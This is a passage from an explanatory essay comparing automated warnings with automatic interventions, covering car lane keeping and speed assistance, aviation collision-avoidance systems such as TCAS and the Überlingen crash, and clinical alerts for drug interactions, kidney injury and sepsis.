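| **Warning, lane keeping and centring** | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) |

Warning alone had no statistically significant effect, whereas both kinds of steering did. The intervals overlap, so these results don't show that steering is better than warning, but they do show that any advantage is much smaller than braking's advantage over warning in the 2022 study.

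The method is also weaker here. Cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits and to be hit from behind elsewhere, so being hit from behind may be a poor measure of how often a car was at risk of leaving the road. The study also left out sideswipes because the researchers couldn't tell which car had drifted.

Lane warnings have long had a poor record. In 2012 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims, found that they seemed to hurt rather than help, though it didn't know why (Claims Journal, 2012). Forward collision systems that could brake were already among the most effective technologies it studied.

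Many drivers switch lane systems off, which may explain some of the difference. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a report for the motoring federation FIA, surveyed almost 13,500 people across Europe and found that 30.7% switched lane keeping off and 29.7% didn't use it. Only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which drivers found more reliable and comfortable.

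The pattern is sharper among truck drivers. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), from the road safety campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that of more than 500 drivers surveyed, 56% switched off lane keeping, 16% speed assistance and only 5% emergency braking. These surveys cover machines that act, and don't give separate figures for forward collision warning or lane departure warning. The British charity Brake found that 35% of its respondents had switched off at least one safety feature, but it didn't report those warnings separately either.

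One reason for the difference may be that emergency braking rarely activates, while a lane system may tug at the wheel several times in one trip. Drivers have much less reason to turn off a system that has never bothered them.

Drivers switching off lane keeping can't explain most of the gap between it and AEB, though. If only half the cars with lane keeping had it on, and their drivers were otherwise typical, a 5.3% reduction across all of them would mean a reduction of about 11% when it was on, still far below the figure for AEB. Performance may matter more, since MdynamiX reports that lane keeping works especially poorly on country roads and in bad weather, where it could otherwise do the most good.

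Having the machine do more of the driving does not necessarily improve safety either. In the BMW and Nissan vehicles that IIHS (2024) studied, partial automation, which controls speed and steering continuously while the driver supervises, added no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Brief interventions when the driver had failed to brake seem to be what prevented crashes.

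### Four ways to respond to a speeding driver

Unlike drifting out of a lane, speeding is often deliberate. About half of American drivers admitted to driving at least 15 miles an hour over the limit in the past month, according to AAA Foundation figures in Claims Journal's *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (2024). A warning can help someone who missed a sign, but deliberate speeders already know they are over the limit.

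The EU requires intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras, maps or both to work out the speed limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires every system to show the driver the limit and lets the carmaker choose how the car responds to speeding.

| Option | What the driver experiences | When it starts | How the rules limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
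| **Cascaded sound** | A flashing sign, then a sound | Sound after 3 to 6 seconds | Sound lasts at most 5 seconds |
| **Cascaded vibration** | A flashing sign, then an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Pedal responds after 3 to 6 seconds | Pedal response lasts at most 12 seconds |
| **Pedal feedback** | A pedal that pushes back | Within 1.5 seconds | Lasts at most 20 seconds |
| **Speed control** | A car that slows itself | Within 1.5 seconds | Deceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared |

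"Cascaded" means the flashing sign comes first. At a steady speed, the second stage follows after three seconds if the driver is at least 30% over the limit and after six seconds if the driver is only slightly over it.

The first option is clearly a warning, and speed control is clearly an intervention, so it is AI-on-the-loop. The pedal that pushes back is harder to classify. The regulation counts it as a warning, but a driver whose foot gives way to the pressure will slow down without deciding to. The pedal's pressure resembles the torque a lane keeping system applies to a steering wheel, except that it acts on the car only through the driver's foot.

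Drivers keep the final say under every option. They can override speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and the rules forbid carmakers from requiring them to push it all the way down. Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. This keeps the system working for people who forget about it, though anyone who dislikes it has to switch it off on every trip.

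Safety campaigners objected to the option of cascaded warning sounds before the rules became final. ETSC's *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2020) argued that nobody had tested such sounds in trials or simulators and that drivers found sounds the most annoying kind of feedback. It cited a carmakers' survey that put the likelihood of drivers switching off such a system at 90%. That figure is a prediction from an industry with an interest in the outcome, but the same companies would choose among the options. The European Commission acknowledged questions about effectiveness and annoyance, and kept the option with a limit on how long the sound may last.

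The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The UK had not made the system mandatory when the EU did, but in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, the RAC expected carmakers to include it there anyway.

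*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020) of the EU's General Safety Regulation requires the Commission to examine how accurate the systems are in real driving, and ETSC (2026) says the Commission has committed to an evaluation in 2027. The Commission has also proposed a ten-year freeze on safety standards for a new class of small electric cars. These cars would still need speed assistance, but ETSC (2026) opposes the freeze because small cars mostly drive in cities, where they share the road with pedestrians and cyclists.

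Carmakers also have to report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system on, separately for each of the four options, and how often drivers override it. The figures could therefore show whether drivers tolerate a sound less well than a pedal that pushes back, but not which option prevents more crashes, since a system that drivers leave on may still have little effect on their speed.

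Accuracy may decide how many drivers leave intelligent speed assist on. To win approval, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and at least 80% on each type of road. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, also counted how often the systems were right when the limit changed. Its team drove an MG, a BMW and a Tesla for just over 4,500 miles, according to Auto Express. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best was right for 98.39% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes.

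The two measures differ because a long stretch of motorway can outweigh several mistakes in villages. A car that shows the right limit for 18 miles of motorway and the wrong one for the next two miles is right for 90% of the distance, even if it misread every sign after the motorway. The measure that counts changes of limit matters more to a driver who hears a false warning with each mistake.

The effect of a misread sign also depends on which option the carmaker chose. If the car reads a limit of 70 as 50, a driver with sound warnings hears a few seconds of noise, while one with speed control has to press the accelerator to stop the car from slowing down. All three cars in Thatcham's tests sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 or 100 miles an hour. Awan reports that such errors can cause harsh braking or acceleration when adaptive cruise control uses the readings.

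### Braking for nothing

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes hard for a danger that isn't there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners complained of unexpected braking while using driver assistance. These complaints show that F is not just theoretical, but they don't give a rate, because many owners never complain and some may misremember what happened.

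The harm from a needless stop depends on what is behind the car. The stop frightens the people inside if the road is empty, but it could kill them if a lorry is close behind. A system with only forward-facing sensors can't distinguish these cases, so it may treat a very dangerous intervention as a mild one.

Phantom braking could also bias the crash studies. PARTS uses crashes in which a car is hit from behind to measure exposure, assuming that AEB doesn't affect how often they happen. But if AEB sometimes brakes for nothing, cars that have it may be hit from behind more often. The method would then treat these extra crashes as extra driving, which would make AEB look better and hide the harm.

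The effect on the main result is probably modest. If AEB made cars 5% more likely to be hit, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS also points to earlier comparisons with miles travelled that support its measure. The 49% figure covers only the crashes that AEB is meant to prevent. Someone deciding whether a car should brake by itself also needs to know how many crashes the braking causes, which this design can't measure.

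Machines often intervene needlessly because they lack context. If a driver moves over to give a cyclist room without signalling, a lane departure warning system only produces a pointless vibration, but a lane keeping system may push the car back toward the cyclist. The driver can resist, but has to do so while passing the cyclist at close range.

The argument for braking anyway is that people react slowly. In the gauge experiment, students whose aid was prone to false alarms responded so slowly that a driver with the same delay would travel about 50 metres at motorway speed before reacting. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, even an accurate warning would come too late for that driver.

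### Pulling up without the pilot

Some aircraft systems only warn pilots that they are about to fly into the ground, and others act to prevent it. Airliners carry ground-proximity warning systems, which tell the pilots to pull up based on the aircraft's height and descent and, in newer versions, a map of the terrain. The pilots have to fly the recovery themselves.

These systems work only if the pilots believe them. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds before impact and that the captain had switched it off, apparently because he thought the terrain database was wrong. The crew had enough time to respond, so slow reactions were not the problem.

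In 2014, the US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which can steer the aircraft away from the ground by itself. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the aircraft has almost no room left, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

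The strongest case for such a system is a pilot who has passed out. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to any warning, so c is zero. A cockpit video made public in 2016 shows this happening to a student pilot over Arizona. His instructor shouts at him over the radio to recover, without effect, and the aircraft pulls itself out of its dive.

But fighter pilots fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up too readily could ruin an attack or steer the aircraft into another's path. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked avoiding a collision third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

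The system limits needless interventions mainly by waiting. An alert pilot would normally pull up before the last moment, so one who hasn't is probably unconscious or unaware of the danger. The delay thus raises both p and m, but it also leaves little margin for error in the map or the predicted path.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Counting each case requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easier for an unconscious student than for a pilot who was reacting late. The count also does not show how often the system pulled up needlessly.

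Airliners couldn't simply copy the design. They can't pull up nearly as hard as a fighter, so an automatic recovery would have to begin much earlier, when it is less certain that the pilots have missed the danger. An airliner also has two pilots, who are unlikely to pass out together. Both differences strengthen the case for warning the pilots instead of acting for them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, show that a needless intervention can be fatal. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. In each crash, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 346 people died in total.

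On the first of these aircraft, which belonged to Lion Air, the same kind of faulty reading had set off both an intervention and a warning the night before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall. That crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using, then flew on to Jakarta and landed safely with the column still shaking.

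## What happens when a warning tells the person what to do?

Telling pilots to pull up adds little to a warning of a mountain ahead, because climbing is almost always the right response. The right response is less obvious when two aircraft are about to collide, because either crew could climb or descend, but neither choice is safe if both crews do the same. Airliners therefore carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which picks a direction and tells the pilots to fly it. TCAS can't move the controls, so it is AI-over-the-loop, but today's rules require pilots to obey it in nearly all circumstances.

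### From a radio reply to "climb, climb"

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation of a mid-air collision, explains how TCAS works. The system sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and the reply includes its altitude. Repeated replies show how fast the two aircraft are closing. In simplified form:

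Time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

If two aircraft are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, they have 48 seconds before they meet. Dividing distance by closing speed is misleading when aircraft drift together slowly, because they can be very close and still appear to have minutes left. TCAS therefore uses a minimum distance as well.

TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when that time falls below 48 seconds. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft appears as a yellow circle on the display. The pilots should look for it and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet.

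If the time falls below 35 seconds and the aircraft are still on course to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. It compares climbing with descending and picks the direction that gives enough room, preferably without taking the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. The voice says "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and the vertical speed indicator marks the rates to fly in green and the rates to avoid in red. The standard rate is 1,500 feet a minute, but if this is not enough, TCAS can raise it to 2,500 or reverse the direction.

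When both aircraft have TCAS, the first computer to select a direction transmits it to the other by data link, and the other selects the opposite. If both select the same direction at the same moment, their transponder addresses determine which one changes.

Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. If two aircraft start at the same altitude, and one climbs while the other descends at the standard rate for the remaining 30 seconds, each moves about 750 feet and they pass about 1,500 feet apart. If both descend at that rate, they stay at the same altitude as each other.

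### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing courses, and air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. They collided near Überlingen, and everyone on board died.

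The table follows BFU's reconstruction of the last 50 seconds.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| **43** | | | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| **36** | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend" | |
| **32** | | | Audible conflict alert sounds |
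| **29** | Crew accepts the repeated instruction | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction |
| **22** | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| **13** | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Controller doesn't hear the report |
| **8** | TCAS: "increase climb" | | |

While the controller was still speaking, the Tupolev's commander, an instructor, told the pilot at the controls to descend. When TCAS called for a climb, a copilot sitting behind them with no official duties pointed this out. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from steepening, but pushed it forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft, a Boeing, was ahead and to the right, when it was on the left.

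The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the first TCAS resolution advisory and descended as instructed. Each crew was therefore following an instruction. TCAS had no information about the controller's instructions, and the controller had no display of the TCAS advisories. According to an analysis by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first resolution advisories accurately.

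Zurich also had a conflict alert, which should have caught the problem earlier. It normally gave a visual warning two minutes before aircraft were due to come too close, but maintenance work had disabled the visual part that night. Staff were told in a memorandum that the radar would run in a fallback mode, but not explicitly that the visual warning would be missing. The audible alert sounded, and later technical checks found no malfunction, but nobody in the room heard it. One controller was working at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

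Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict alert more than two minutes before the collision, but they weren't responsible for either aircraft and couldn't direct them. They tried eleven times to phone the responsible controller in Zurich, but the maintenance work had also cut off the direct lines. They didn't broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because their rules required them to coordinate with that controller first.

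The BFU named two immediate causes: air traffic control in Zurich noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against a TCAS resolution advisory to climb. It also blamed the TCAS rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the international regulations differently because they were ambiguous.

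### Which instruction comes first

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these rules, later gave resolution advisories priority over controllers. American pilots already put TCAS first, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*. Pilots must follow an advisory, and must not manoeuvre against it, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. The exception, according to OPSGROUP, a network for pilots and flight operators, is when something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. The crew reports the manoeuvre to the controller as soon as possible, and the controller doesn't try to redirect the aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

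Giving TCAS priority makes sense even though a controller sees more of the surrounding traffic. TCAS recalculates every second, while Zurich's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. TCAS can also coordinate its instructions to both aircraft, whereas a controller who speaks to one crew can't be sure what the other is about to do. A fixed priority also means the crew doesn't have to judge which source is better with half a minute left.

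Engineers also changed TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the first advisories, and that this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal. A booklet from the American regulator, the FAA, describes how version 7.1 of the software improved reversals when one aircraft is chasing the other vertically. That version also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", to make it clearer that pilots need to reduce their rate of climb or descent.

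### How often pilots comply

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to check whether pilots followed 1,176 first resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Their stricter method compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. By this measure, 38% of pilots were complying after eight seconds, and 55% after 12 seconds when the advisory lasted that long.

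Their second method, which allowed pilots five seconds to react and accounted for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed, put compliance at 55% after eight seconds. Another 31% of pilots were manoeuvring in the right direction but too weakly, so about 14% did nothing, overdid it or went the wrong way. OPSGROUP's higher figure of 34% manoeuvring in the wrong direction comes from the stricter method. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the stricter method counts too many responses as opposite. For instance, an aircraft that was climbing fast when TCAS issued an instruction to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, even though the pilot has begun to respond.

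Pilots complied least when TCAS told them to climb or descend, with compliance no higher than 33% by either method. The study did not investigate why. A common explanation is that pilots can see the other aircraft and trust their eyes, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It should apply especially at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, yet above 29,000 feet, pilots' responses to only 4 of 28 climb advisories met the stricter standard after eight seconds.

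Some crews may think the instruction is unnecessary. About 65% of the advisories told pilots to level off, typically as they approached their assigned altitude with another aircraft at the next level. According to *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, TCAS extrapolates the current flight path and doesn't account for the aircraft being about to level off. The crew knows the aircraft will level off, so they may see the advisory as a false alarm.

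FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions two other possible reasons: reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of regulatory scrutiny afterwards. Lack of recent training probably explains few cases. In *TCAS RA Survey*, only about 5% of pilots involved in events where a crew didn't follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. But training covered the rarer, more demanding advisories, such as those to cross the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time.

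Small errors can also make compliance look worse than it is. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in only 68% of experimental runs, but complied on average for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

### Letting the autopilot obey

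Under the standard Airbus procedure, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the resolution advisory by hand. A newer function lets the autopilot fly the advisory. A traffic advisory arms the function, and a resolution advisory makes the autopilot climb or descend at a rate just inside the green zone. Once the conflict is over, the aircraft returns to its selected altitude. Pilots can also fly the manoeuvre themselves with guidance bars on the display, or go back to the standard procedure at any time.

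In more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of resolution advisories, according to Safety First. This shows that pilots accept the function, but it doesn't show that the function prevents more collisions. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, an automatic response increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

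Another Airbus function prevents some "level off" advisories. If a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft has almost reached its assigned altitude, the flight guidance system reduces the vertical speed. TCAS then often doesn't need to issue a resolution advisory, which seems better than giving pilots an order they think they can ignore.

### How ACAS X chooses

MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other American research organisations developed ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems, for the FAA. TCAS chooses advisories using rules written by engineers, with fixed thresholds such as 35 seconds. ACAS X instead uses a probability model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, with a very high penalty for a near-collision and much lower ones for alerting the crew or reversing an advisory.

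Before any aircraft uses ACAS X, a computer builds a table by dynamic programming, working backward from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds and time remaining, it calculates the expected cost of every possible advisory, including no advisory, assuming the system will choose as well as possible from then on. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation every second, looks up the costs and picks the advisory with the lowest.

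Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. An alert now would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 2. An alert one second later would leave a 5 in 10,000 chance and an expected penalty of 6, but the system will need it only if the conflict persists. If there is a 10% chance of that, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.6, so the system stays silent. If the chance is 50%, waiting has an expected penalty of 3, so the system alerts the crew now. Unlike a simple warning threshold, this calculation compares warning now with warning later.

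Engineers can change the costs and recompute the table instead of rewriting rules, but a huge table of numbers is harder to inspect than a rule. The version for airliners keeps the kinds of advisory that pilots know from TCAS, and even a better-timed instruction to climb fails if the crew descends.

### Informing, advising and directing

A warning informs when it describes a situation, as a traffic advisory does. It advises when it recommends an action that the person may turn down, and it directs when the person is expected to carry out the action, as with a resolution advisory, despite its name.

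*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype that advises a crew on choosing another airport when, for example, the weather deteriorates. It takes account of fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. The crew can discuss the options with the system and stays in charge.

Whether a message is an order or advice depends on what the person may do if they disagree, and the wording doesn't always show this. "Climb, climb" sounds like an order, but when the rules on TCAS were contradictory, one crew could treat it as an order and another as advice.

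Pilots can also switch TCAS to "TA-only" mode, in which it issues traffic advisories but no resolution advisories, so it informs them without telling them what to do. They may need this mode after an engine failure, for instance, when the aircraft might not be able to climb as instructed. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over two weeks, aircraft spent at least five minutes in this mode above 10,000 feet on 696 of 122,068 flights. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode.

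Scales of machine autonomy can miss whether people have to obey a system's warnings. The European aviation regulator's six categories for AI, listed in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, range from machine learning support to an AI that runs everything with no possibility of human intervention. The categories grade what the machine may do, so a system that can only warn pilots would rank low even if they had to obey it.

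Telling people what to do makes most sense when they have no time to check the instruction and the right action depends on what someone else does. In the air, the right action depends on another crew less often than Überlingen might suggest. In 912 of the 1,084 encounters in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, only one of the aircraft received a resolution advisory. But a crew can't assume that the other crew has no advisory, and if it does have one, improvising could put both aircraft on the same path.

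### Does the pilot still decide?

There is a good case that the pilot still decides what to do. Under the standard procedure, the aircraft doesn't follow a resolution advisory until someone flies it. The crew must also judge whether a greater danger justifies refusing the advisory, as it may when they are told to climb while close to stalling. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Who is legally responsible is a separate question.

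The case against is that the important choice comes before the pilot hears the voice. TCAS has already selected the direction, and ICAO decided years earlier that pilots should follow it. The crew has about five seconds to start responding and can't redo the calculation or see the other crew's instruction. A pilot who follows TCAS as trained resembles Baum and Laux's person who clicks "approve" without thinking, although the designers of TCAS intended pilots to obey without deliberating.

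The two answers concern different decisions. TCAS determines whether the aircraft should climb or descend, and the crew decides whether there is a reason to refuse. The crew's decision can save the aircraft, but it is narrow, and calling the pilot the decision-maker without qualification hides how much TCAS has determined.

Letting the autopilot fly the advisory narrows the crew's role further. The aircraft now follows TCAS unless the pilot stops it, which in Baum and Laux's terms turns the pilot from a gate into a switch. This protects a crew that is slow or confused, but if there is a good reason to refuse the advisory, the crew now has to notice it and intervene in time.

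## Do automatic warnings improve medical care?

Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction in nearly all circumstances, but doctors can dismiss most warnings in a patient's electronic record, and they dismiss many of them. A medical warning helps only if it changes what a clinician does and that change benefits the patient.

### Drug alerts and the override button

When a doctor orders a drug, the electronic record checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and often their age and kidney function. If the combination matches an entry in a database of known hazards, an alert appears before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert, sometimes after giving a reason.

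*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding an alert can be reasonable even when the alert is correct. For example, some antibiotics strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, but a doctor who has already planned extra blood tests learns nothing from an alert about prescribing them together.

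Someone has to read the patients' charts to find out how many overrides are justified. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) did this for outpatients in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*. Prescribers overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. If the checked overrides were typical, prescribers appropriately overrode about 28% of all alerts and inappropriately overrode about 25%.

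Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference. It probably needs to remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why prescribers override the kidney alerts.

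Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at greater risk. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

Hospitals can make alerts harder to override, but this can delay treatment that patients need. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that blocked nearly all orders combining warfarin with one particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. An alert that blocks an order has direct access to the control surface, so it is closer to AI-on-the-loop than to a warning.

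### An accurate alert about failing kidneys

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors diagnose it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A computer can check laboratory results for the same rise, so its alerts are almost guaranteed to be accurate.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of whether such alerts help patients. The trial's dataset, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), covers 6,030 adults in six hospitals, four of them teaching hospitals. Software identified patients with the condition and randomly assigned them to an alert or to usual care.

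According to the NHS's summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the other patients. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. That interval ranges from a 7% reduction in the risk of these outcomes to a 13% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Clinicians responded only slightly to the alerts. Physician's Weekly reports that they ordered more urine tests, and measured creatinine and recorded the diagnosis more often. These steps don't treat the kidneys. No standard drug reverses acute kidney injury, so doctors look for the cause, adjust fluids and stop drugs that could make it worse. An alert that names only the condition leaves them to work out which of these the patient needs, and they may already be doing it.

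The result was worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual care group, or about one extra death for every 14 patients. More urine tests seem unlikely to have caused these deaths. The alerts may have prompted unhelpful changes in treatment, or the difference may be partly chance, since these hospitals treated only about an eighth of the patients. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a message is harmless because it has no direct effect on treatment.

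*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a 2024 trial, counts ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which found better outcomes for patients. Three randomised trials had less favourable results, and an earlier trial by Wilson found more dialysis among surgical patients whose clinicians received alerts.

Many of the non-randomised studies compare patients before and after a hospital introduces alerts, which can mislead. If alerts lead doctors to record milder cases they used to miss, the average patient with a recorded kidney injury will look healthier afterwards even if treatment has not changed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. Patients whose clinicians received alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injury was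 less likely to progress.

An alert might help more if it recommended something specific. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested alerts about patients who had acute kidney injury and were taking drugs that could make it worse. According to The Hospitalist, the trial had more than 5,000 participants, and clinicians who received the alerts stopped more of these drugs. Outcomes improved in one subgroup of patients. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2021 trial, but the subgroup benefit needs confirmation.

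Hospitals can also combine an alert with a care bundle, a list of steps for staff to follow. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that mortality fell after a teaching hospital in South America introduced both. More patients also had an injury that stayed at the mildest stage after the change. The bundle might have kept their injury from getting worse, but the hospital might also have been identifying milder cases.

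Doctors may not follow even specific advice from a specialist. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial at one hospital in which a machine-learning score identified patients at high risk of kidney injury. The score worked reasonably well, since 38.9% of these patients developed the condition. For some of them, a high score triggered an early consultation with a kidney specialist. The consultations produced more recommendations, but the treating doctors seldom followed them, and the researchers found no difference in kidney injury, length of stay or deaths in hospital.

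### Two alarms for sepsis

Sepsis seems a better target for a warning because doctors know how to treat it. It occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment usually begins with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

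Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis model from Epic, which makes electronic record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of the first version at the University of Michigan's hospital. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) published a prospective study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University had developed and introduced at five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives accuracy and alert figures for TREWS.

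| | Epic, version 1 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of sepsis cases detected (sensitivity)** | 33% | 82% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 12% | 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated |
| **Share of hospital encounters with an alert** | 18% | About 7% |
| **Effect on patients** | Not tested | Mortality 3.3 percentage points lower after a prompt response |

For every 1,000 hospital stays in Michigan, the Epic model would have flagged about 181. About 22 of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed another 44 who did. TREWS appears to do much better, with fewer alerts and more detections, but the studies measured accuracy differently. Wong and colleagues applied a fixed definition of sepsis to the records, while the 38% for TREWS counts alerts that clinicians confirmed, and seeing the alert may have influenced their judgement. At the hospital studied in *Human–machine teaming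 is key to AI adoption*, TREWS also alerted staff only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably reduced false alarms but gave staff less time to respond.

A high detection rate can also overstate the usefulness of a model that flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. If a doctor orders a blood culture, the model can use that order as a clue. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, one reported measure of the Epic model's accuracy was 87% on all the data, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. A warning is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis.

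The scoring method also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge sepsis prediction models by each patient's highest score. A model that updates its prediction throughout a long stay then gets credit if any prediction crosses the threshold, even if most of the others for that patient were useless.

### Does a fast response save lives?

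In a study of TREWS, Adams and colleagues monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not.

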